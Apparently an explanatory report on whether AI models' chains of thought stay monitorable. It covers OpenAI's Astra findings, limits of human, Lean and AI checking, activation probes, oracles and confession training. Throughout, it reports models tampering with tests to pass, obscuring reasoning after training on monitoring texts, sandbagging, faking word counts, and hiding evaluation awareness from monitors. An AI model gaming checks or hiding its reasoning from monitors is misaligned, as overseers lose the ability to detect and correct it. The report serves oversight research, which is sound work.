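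Another check on the trend is whether Astra's perplexity predicts its no-CoT capability. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written digest of draganover's post, reports that OpenAI's fitted line includes Astra, which makes the model look normal. When draganover fitted a line to earlier models only, Astra came out about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. That figure deserves caution because it comes second-hand from an AI-written source and relies on extrapolating beyond the models used to fit the line. If it is right, better text prediction doesn't account for all of Astra's gain in no-CoT capability.

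Mowshowitz also points to reinforcement learning. In March, OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their chain of thought. Korbak found that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, and acknowledged that this had not happened with previous models. Reinforcement learning normally makes a model more capable, so greater capability can't by itself explain why the effect changed direction. Either OpenAI changed the training, or the same training affects a stronger model differently. OpenAI says in the system card that it is studying whether it can reverse the increase in future runs.

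The last objection is that the design did change. OpenAI says that Astra's recurrent depth is limited and had little effect on monitorability. But OpenAI's November study reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and draganover also thinks looped designs add to the effect of lower perplexity. Both points are compatible with Korbak's statement if Astra's loop is small enough, but they don't show how much the loop contributes.

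Mowshowitz thinks everyone, including OpenAI, should hope that OpenAI is wrong. If capability alone caused the decline, he expects CoT monitoring to fail within a year unless someone finds a way to improve it.

### Other possible causes

Since 2025, developers and researchers have published a great deal about reading models' CoTs. Newer models may learn from this material that somebody is likely to read theirs. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's explanation ignores this possibility.

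There is some experimental evidence that a change in training text can lower a model's monitorability even if the model becomes no more capable. Haskins and colleagues found that after training on documents about monitoring, models with more controllable CoTs were more likely to obscure their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* includes a model whose CoT became less monitorable after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. But researchers wrote those documents for the experiments and trained the models on them in concentrated form, whereas discussions of monitoring make up a tiny part of a leading model's training text.

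Supervision of the model's messages is another possible explanation. Korbak ruled out direct pressure on the CoT, but Korbak and colleagues had treated indirect pressure as a separate threat in 2025. If the grading of messages had affected Astra's reasoning, its scores should have fallen most in tests that require an agent to take many actions in a row. They did fall in ShadeArena, but also in Health Queries, where the model only answers a question about a patient. Grading could still affect reasoning about such questions because the parameters are shared, so the results are inconclusive. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility of accidental grading, which OpenAI had found in some earlier models.

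Comparing companies gives a rough check on this. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's Claude models used to have far more control over their CoTs than OpenAI's models, possibly because of Anthropic's accidental grading, and that Astra has now caught up. With one standard prompt, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain either result. Nor can they explain how METR (2026) tripled the control scores of open-weight models with 240 training examples.

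No-CoT capability seems more closely tied to general progress than controllability is. OpenAI's November study links no-CoT capability to perplexity and architecture, and controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The two might therefore rise together across generations only because OpenAI improved pretraining and expanded later training at the same time. If so, developers may be able to reverse much of the gain in controllability, but they may have to give up better pretraining to reverse the gain in no-CoT capability.

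### Capability and monitorability in small models

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also tested the link between capability and monitorability directly. It calculated how task performance correlated with monitorability across many versions of each of its two small models, saved during training.

The correlations between performance and monitorability were weak and inconsistent. In the smaller model, the correlation was positive in mathematics but often negative elsewhere. In the larger model, it was negative in mathematics and positive in programming. Training the smaller model only on following instructions made it highly monitorable but considerably lowered its performance. Monitorability depended on whether the model had trained on instruction-following tasks, not on how well it did them.

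One comparison shows how easily capability can take the blame for something else. The researchers trained the smaller model on the same mathematics problems with three different limits on the length of its responses:

| Maximum length in training | Average g-mean² | g-mean² in programming |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.29 | 0.30 |

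The models with the longer limits performed slightly better. Someone who saw only the finished models might conclude that greater capability had made them harder to monitor, when the researchers had changed nothing but the length limit. (Guan and colleagues' finding that longer CoTs are easier to monitor concerns how much a trained model writes, which is a different matter.)

Both models were also more monitorable on easier problems. On a set of logic puzzles, monitorability fell as the puzzles got bigger. The researchers suspect that a model facing a problem beyond its ability may rely on a hint without making that clear in its reasoning. A smarter model finds the same puzzle easier, so this effect would make more capable models more monitorable, the opposite of what OpenAI's mechanism implies. Both effects could be real, because a CoT may be most informative when the model can solve the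 problem but needs to write out its reasoning, and less informative when the problem is too hard or trivial.

The weak correlation in these small models is poor evidence against a strong one in frontier models like Astra. Models this small can do little reasoning in a single pass, so they barely have the ability that OpenAI blames for the decline. Most of the tests measured whether hints had influenced an answer, and none involved an agent working on a long task.

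The study does show that capability can rise without monitorability falling. In OpenAI's larger experiments, Guan and colleagues had also found that equally capable models could differ greatly in monitorability.

### What a correlation across generations can show

A correlation across only a few model generations is unreliable because one very unusual model can determine almost the entire result. In an invented example, three models have no-CoT horizons of 2, 3 and 4 minutes and control scores of 3%, 1% and 2%. The correlation between horizon and control is −0.5. Adding a fourth model with a horizon of 30 minutes and a control score of 60% raises the correlation to 0.997. Korbak's correlation carries this risk because it includes Astra, though it may not depend on Astra to this extent.

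Studying more generations would not remove the deeper problem that developers change many things at once. A new model usually has more pretraining, newer data, more reinforcement learning and more work as an agent. Anything that increases with each generation will correlate with everything else that does, including the number of published papers about CoT monitoring.

A simple equation for the step from Sol to Astra makes the difficulty clear:

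ΔM = b × ΔC + a + d + s

Here ΔM is the change in monitorability, ΔC is the gain in capability, and b is the effect of each unit of capability on monitorability. The effects of the new architecture, the new data and the supervision of messages are a, d and s. If monitorability fell by 0.10, capability could account for all of the drop, or for only 0.02, with the new data accounting for the other 0.08. OpenAI can measure ΔM and, roughly, ΔC, but b, a, d and s are still unknown, and there is only one equation. Each further generation of models adds an equation, but its changes in design and training also add unknowns.

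### A controlled comparison

To separate the causes, a developer would have to train models that differ only in ways it has chosen. It could vary four things:

- pretraining compute, to make a weaker and a stronger model;
- architecture, with or without a loop;
- training text, with or without material about CoT monitoring;
- supervision, with or without grading of the messages mixed into the reasoning.

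Two settings for each give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Training each combination three times, to allow for chance, would take 48 runs.

Changing one thing at a time would cost less, but it could miss causes that work together. For example, training data about monitoring might have no effect on a weak model but a large effect on one strong enough to act on it. Monitorability would then decline only in capable models, yet a developer could prevent the decline by filtering the data, so both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

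A loop may itself make a model more capable, which makes it hard to separate the architecture's effect on monitorability from the effect of capability. A fair test would compare the looped model with an ordinary one that has similar benchmark scores and the same opaque serial depth. Redwood Research has proposed a standard measure of this depth. If the two models were equally monitorable, the loop would be no worse for monitoring than any other way of adding the same depth.

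The developer would need to use the same monitor and test questions for all the models. It should compare their scores both at equal CoT length and at each model's usual length. If capability lowers monitorability mainly by shortening CoTs, comparing them only at equal length would hide the effect.

Nobody is likely to train 48 models of Astra's size, and smaller ones might not show the effect. Korbak found that control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning but not during its predecessors', which suggests that some effects appear only in recent models. A more practical test would start from a version of Astra saved partway through reinforcement learning. OpenAI could continue the training twice, once as before and once without a suspected cause, such as the grading of messages. If control rose equally in both runs, that cause would become much less likely. OpenAI has already used retraining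 to study accidental grading in GPT-5.4 Instant. The proposed test couldn't isolate the effects of pretraining, which is over by then.

OpenAI's November study examined several of these factors, but it measured no-CoT capability and controllability rather than monitorability itself.

Outsiders can't run these experiments on leading models, so they have to compare what different companies' models do. If equally capable models from two companies differed widely in monitorability, capability could not be the whole explanation for how monitorable a model is. That comparison requires comparable figures, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought improves that detection. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no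 company disclosed all four.

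## Whether checkers keep up with stronger models

A better monitor can extract more information from the same chain of thought, so checking could keep pace even if chains of thought became somewhat less informative. But stronger models also produce more and harder work to check.

### Why checking is often easier than solving

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand can take two dozen divisions, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Outcome-based reinforcement learning relies on this difference, which lets a simple program mark thousands of attempts at a problem it could not solve.

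The checker's advantage depends on what the solver claims. A solver who says that 8,641 is prime has no factors to show, and the simplest check is to try every prime up to 89, which takes as much work as the solver's own search for factors. Monitors have the same difficulty. A monitor needs only the line where 90 became 81 to show that the online shop's agent tampered with a test, but it has to understand all thirty files to show that an agent did nothing wrong in any of them.

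Long arguments are harder to check than short ones because a single wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Suppose a reader wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps and overlooks 10% of wrong ones. In a sound proof of 10 steps, this reader will usually raise no objections. In a sound proof of 500 steps, the reader will raise about five false objections, and someone has to settle each of them. If one step is wrong, the reader still has a 10% chance of missing it.

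Some questions have no answer to check against. Even after a year of work on a research plan, it may be unclear whether the plan deserved the time, since nobody will have tried the alternatives. A checker's verdict can then be compared only with other people's opinions.

### Weak monitors for strong models

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. One possible answer is to have a weaker model that people trust read the code.

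The best-known evidence that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one comes from Baker and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which GPT-4o caught 95% of an agent's cheating when it could read the agent's chain of thought (CoT). The agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time and was better at hard reasoning than o3-mini. Reading the CoT helped most with the cheat that was harder to see in the agent's actions, raising the share caught from 40% to 93%. For the other cheat, the share rose from 80% to 97%. Reading the CoT did not lead to many more false alarms. Roughly 77% of GPT-4o's flags matched one of the two known cheats, compared with 81% when it saw only actions. Even GPT-4o-mini, a still weaker programmer, caught some of the cheating.

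GPT-4o didn't have to be as good a programmer as the agent, because the agent had often written down what it was doing. The result is limited because it depends on the agent continuing to do so. The 95% figure covers only two simple cheats, which Baker and colleagues could count because a plain text search found them afterwards. Their staff spotted one of the two at the same time as the monitor did. The researchers had no such count for cheats that worked on only one problem, and could say only that they had not found many that the monitor missed.

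A developer can also give a weak monitor more time to reason. Guan and colleagues found that this improved its performance against a stronger agent, especially when the monitor could read the agent's CoT. But extra reasoning can't recover what the agent never wrote, so it would probably have helped little with the short or empty CoTs behind many of GPT-6 Astra's lower scores.

A weak monitor can keep up with a much stronger model as long as the model writes down what it is doing. If the monitor sees only the model's actions, it has to understand the task itself, so the difference in their abilities matters much more.

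### Models that grade each step

A checker can also grade a solution line by line. If a model writes 785,060 instead of 786,060 for one of four partial products, a grader that checks only the final sum can mark the answer wrong, but a line-by-line grader can identify the line with the error.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematics solutions. They had it pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers.

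Zheng and colleagues' *ProcessBench* (2025) tests how well this works on harder material. It contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, and the checker must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Specialised step graders did poorly on problems harder than those they had trained on. General language models did better if they could reason first. On a 100-point scale that combines the two abilities, GPT-4o scored 62 and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 88. These models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that training that made models better at solving mathematics problems also made them better at finding mistakes.

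But a step grader looks for errors, and an agent can misbehave without making any. If the shop's agent reasons that the test compares the price with 90, that the program returns 81, and that changing the number will make the test pass, every step is correct. A developer who uses a step grader's scores as a training reward is also grading the CoT, which is safe only if the reward for the steps doesn't conflict with the reward for the result.

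### Mathematics and the 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A few specialists can review ten proofs, but on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had come with code for Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that software can check. About 45% of the 722 had, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

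Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. If one doesn't, the proof fails to compile. Lean would normally catch a sign error like those that invalidated the three manuscripts. It can have bugs, and Xena mentions one that affected Lean's soundness, but long arguments are much less of a problem for it than for a human reader.

Checking long proofs still takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines of code, too many for a person to check by reading. The blogger tried to compile it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete files, but ran out of memory. It compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory.

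Lean cannot check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people care about. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the statement also required a to be less than zero. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement would be true whatever the answer to Fermat's problem, and a very short proof would compile.

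An expert can spot such a slip in two lines, but some statements are far longer. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines to state, on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the ones for the sporadic groups. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the list false, and so impossible to prove.

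The code may also prove less than the paper does. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and estimates that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the whole result, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that software had checked all of it. The blogger expected the remaining code to pass the necessary tests, but as of November nobody had run them systematically.

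AI is also making formal checks easier to produce. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven specialists in formal mathematics, welcome the new tools but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Definitions are one place where haste could be harmful, because a wrong one in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it.

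In mathematics, the checking of proof steps has kept up with stronger models where proofs are written in Lean. This checking doesn't use the model's chain of thought, so it would still work if that text became unreadable. People have fallen behind on the remaining work of comparing formal statements with what the papers claim and reading the OpenAI manuscripts that have no Lean code, which are more than half of the total.

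### Code review when output doubles

Software companies usually have a second programmer review a proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a medium-sized company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

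The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because more people were also writing code, the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

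The share that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI tools went from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Combined with the growth in volume, the human shares imply roughly the following:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
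| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than before and commenting on about two thirds more pull requests. But the number of pull requests that no second person looked at had grown ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without commenting.

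Quality did not obviously fall as a result. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Their measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Fewer people were also looking at the changes, and a team undoes a bad change only after someone notices the problem.

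This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most, so its increase in output was probably larger than usual. Reviewers elsewhere are also under strain. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the people with the most to review may have been the most likely to use AI. Respondents found it more useful when the organisation gave them time for reviewing, when developers checked their code more before submitting it, and when reviewers focused on the most important questions.

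A similar change may be happening in the code used for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of the rest, about the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the review rate fell from around 50% to below 30%.

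Human review of software has clearly fallen behind. Whether checking as a whole has fallen behind depends on how good AI reviewers are, and none of these studies measured how many serious faults AI reviewers miss. An AI reviewer also usually sees the finished change without the reasoning behind it, which makes it a weaker check, like a monitor that sees only a model's actions.

### Judging research proposals

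Much safety research can't be checked by compiling a proof or running tests. If developers want AI to do more of this work, they need to know whether it can tell a good research idea from a bad one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* by having models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and comparing the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

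The researchers had difficulty agreeing with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers individually scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% for revised judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated human agreement on these pairs was 77%.

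The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agentic work.

With only 92 pairs, even 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed every time would get at least 55 right, or about 60%, about 4% of the time. If 20 models had all guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one did at least as well as Fable 5.

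Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when both proposals address the same question because they focus too much on how well each one answers it. This could lead a model to prefer a proposal that fits the question closely over one that would teach researchers more. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

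A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. If so, giving the judges more time or letting them search the web might change both the labels and the models' scores.

Another benchmark shows that a model's verdict can depend heavily on the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) has models sort research proposals into sound and unsound ones, and compares some of the results with the judgement of experts who had read only the proposal. Given a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, recognised all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. That is an improvement, but a laboratory using the model as a reviewer would still have approved nearly half of the unsound proposals.

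Checking seems to lag further behind problem-solving in research judgement than in mathematics or software, because even some of the best models at agentic work choose between proposals at close to chance. Progress would also be hardest to recognise in this field. *TASTE* treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose a point whenever it disagreed with them.

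## Reading a model's activations instead of its text

Reasoning that a model never writes down still leaves a trace in its activations, but even better checkers of text and actions can't recover it. Some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, can support reading chains of thought or eventually replace it.

One argument for reading activations doesn't depend on CoTs getting worse. Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at hard tasks, and its usefulness for monitoring was accidental. The forward pass that produces each token also computes far more than that token can convey. A model could therefore do something harmful before it starts writing, or while it writes about something else. On this argument, monitors will eventually have to read internal states, though it's an open question whether today's tools are good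 enough.

### How to train a probe

The simplest tool is the probe, the kind of small detector that OpenAI runs as the first stage of its internal monitoring. To train one that detects lying, for example, researchers would:

1. collect several thousand responses and label each one as a lie or not;
2. run the model on each response and save its activations at one layer and one token, often the last;
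3. fit a set of weights that separates the two groups;
4. choose a threshold on responses set aside for that purpose;
5. test the probe on responses it has never seen.

For a linear probe, the most common kind, the estimate is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. If the activations were only 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2, the weighted sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. With b = −0.5, the probe's estimate of the chance of a lie would be about 73%. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes far less computation than running the model, so a developer can apply it to everything a model does.

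In 2025 UK AISI tried deception probes on two open-weight Llama models that it had told to underperform on purpose. The probes worked extremely well, but these were toy set-ups in which researchers knew exactly when the model was sandbagging.

### A probe against a text monitor

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared probes with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from four standard tests, with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting.

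Suppose a model answers C without a hint and B with a hint towards B. Mirtaheri and Belkin call this motivated. If it answers B both times, it is merely aligned with the hint. With the hint, the model answers B in both cases, and Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only responses whose CoT didn't mention the hint, so a monitor has to rely on subtler signs to tell them apart. The models always chose their most probable token, so a changed answer couldn't be due to random sampling, as METR had found some were in Anthropic's hint test.

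The text monitor was GPT-5-nano, which saw the prompt, the CoT, the answer and a description of how the hint worked. Mirtaheri and Belkin scored both methods by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random motivated case above a random aligned one (0.5 is guessing). Probes that read the activations at the end of the CoT clearly beat the monitor on Qwen and Gemma, and beat it by a smaller margin on Llama. Probes that read the activations before the model had written anything did about as well as the monitor with the whole text. These early probes reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 on a harder version of the task, in which they also had to rule out cases where the model would resist the hint.

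Another probe was used to predict which option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the CoT, close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint just before answering, even in a CoT that never mentions it.

A sceptic could, with some reason, give little weight to the probes' margin over the monitor. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model and had no labelled examples to learn from, while the probes had thousands. The comparison also left out every CoT that mentioned the hint, and those are the cases a text monitor finds easiest. Similar doubts apply to the DeepSeek-R1 study by Boppana and colleagues, in which a detector could predict answers earlier than a reader of the text. The reader could decline to name an answer when the text was inconclusive, which may explain some of its delay.

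### Five tasks on which reading fails

A fairer comparison needs a stronger monitor and tasks where reading is known to be hard. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, provides five:

- predicting when a model will stop reasoning;
- detecting self-destructive behaviour;
- estimating how uncertain the model would be if it had to answer at once;
- identifying sycophancy, where the model gives in to the user's opinion;
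- flagging answers that the model would rarely give.

Methods trained on a task's own data could do well on these, but ready-made methods and ordinary language-model monitors had trouble generalising. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe a larger version with nine tasks, which used GPT-5.2 as the monitor and sometimes gave it a few labelled examples. They tested each method on data like its training data and on unfamiliar data. Methods that weren't language models did best on six of the nine tasks.

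In one task, the monitor reads part of a chain of thought and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens. On unfamiliar data, every type of probe had an AUC above 0.90, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. But GPT-5.2 failed mostly because it predicted an imminent end too often, in at least 93% of cases when the true rate was 50%. Rewording the prompt never fixed this.

In another test, a user keeps telling the model Gemma 3 27B that its answers are wrong, and the monitor predicts whether Gemma will use a command to delete itself. Linear probes scored much higher than the text monitors on g-mean², but the two scored similarly on AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. So the text monitors picked up most of the signal, but their cut-off was in the wrong place.

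One of the methods that beat GPT-5.2 uses only the text of the CoT, not the model's activations. It counts words and learns from labelled examples which ones matter. Some of the advantage over GPT-5.2 therefore comes from training on the task, and a text monitor could be trained on it too.

The results for hints from a "Stanford professor" show how unstable the ranking is. The familiar data were exam questions, mostly in science and medicine, and the unfamiliar data were questions about everyday physics:

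| Method | g-mean², familiar data | g-mean², unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe, which reads activations across the whole CoT | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The probe performed best in the cases that mattered most. On sycophancy, though, a linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but around chance on judging sarcasm, where the monitors also scored around chance. The abstract of *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, which presents the nine-task benchmark, concludes that no method dominates. Human reviewers often did no better than chance. Internal methods sometimes beat text monitors, but the evidence doesn't show that they generally do.

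### Tracing an answer to its causes

A probe can show that a hint is present in the activations without showing that the model used it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on have any causal role. Other methods are meant to answer that question by breaking the model's computation into parts.

The usual first step is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

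h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Most of the amounts a are zero for any given text. Researchers look at the texts in which a direction is active and give the direction a label, such as "apology" or "Texas". They then check how well the label predicts where the direction will be active next. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest step and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

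In circuit tracing, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to features in later layers and, through them, to the next token. They test the resulting causal graph by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations. In one case they asked the model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4. The model can't compute that cosine without tools. It wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated it, but the graph traced the 0.8 back to the 4 in the prompt. In another case the model was writing a couplet, and features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit" instead. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite the paper as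 evidence that models plan ahead.

This is much stronger evidence about a particular answer than a probe's score, because it tests the cause by experiment. It is also slow, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each prompt covers one short piece of text, whereas an agent's record may run to millions of tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that these tools "don't speak for themselves".

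### Describing activations in words

Newer methods train a language model to interpret activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations and a question as input, and answer in plain language. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. It is then trained on conversations about activations, on yes-or-no questions, and on predicting the tokens that came before or after a set of activations. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a new set of labels for each question. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and repeats the question with the options reversed in case their order affects the answer.

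Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) went further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method uses two models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description in English, and a reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to turn it back into the original numbers. The verbaliser's reward is higher the closer the reconstruction ĥ comes:

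reward = −(1/d) × Σ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

Here d is the length of the list. Nobody has to supply the right description. Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies of the target, so they first learned from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares reading a model's activations with reading the text. The researchers trained a verbaliser on Qwen3-8B and tested it on hidden attributes, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. Qwen3-8B then guessed the attribute from either the essay itself or the verbaliser's descriptions of four to eight of its activations on the essay. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, so its activations held information that it couldn't or wouldn't report from the text.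 A stronger reader might have found the same clues in the essay.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave verbalisers to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The blog monkfrom.earth credits the same work with finding signs that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. The CoT rarely showed this awareness. The finding would matter a great deal for safety tests, but there is no independent record of whether Claude believed it was being tested against which to check the 26% figure.

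### Whether the descriptions are true

The main technical objection to these methods is text inversion. An activation contains a lot of information about the nearby text, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from it, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this makes oracles hard to evaluate.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good test. Researchers took three versions of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it, and gave all three the same user message. The verbaliser, trained only on the base model, produced a different answer for each. The text was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations.

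That rules out the objection in one case, but a description can draw on the activations and still be wrong. The reward depends only on how well the reconstructor can recover the activations. If the verbaliser wrote "the writer is angry" about every text in French, the reconstructor could learn that this phrase means French, and the pair would score well even when the sentence was false. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions contain false claims and vary with the layer. Anthropic has changed a model's output by editing a description, which is causal evidence, but only for the examples it tried.

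Descriptions can also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can develop blind spots after further training, failing to mention concepts that are present in the activations. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried a simpler way to find out what a model knows about its own behaviour, which is to train the model to report it. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, about whether it followed its instructions. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, graders judge the main answer on qualities such as correctness, style and safety, but judge the confession only on honesty. Admitting to a hacked test raises the confession's reward without lowering the main answer's reward. ML Safety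 Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers added confession training to ordinary reinforcement learning for GPT-5, in 25% of cases.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that had to write sentences with set numbers of words. It didn't count the words, but put a number such as "(12)", often the wrong one, after each sentence to make it look as if it had. In its confession, the model admitted that it hadn't met the counts. During training, the main answers got better at fooling a weak grader while the confessions became more accurate.

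OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4% on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, meaning that the model broke a rule and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it didn't confess to depends on how often it broke the rules. In 1,000 cases, 44 would be unconfessed violations, which would be 11% of all violations if the model broke the rules 400 times and half if it broke them 88 times.

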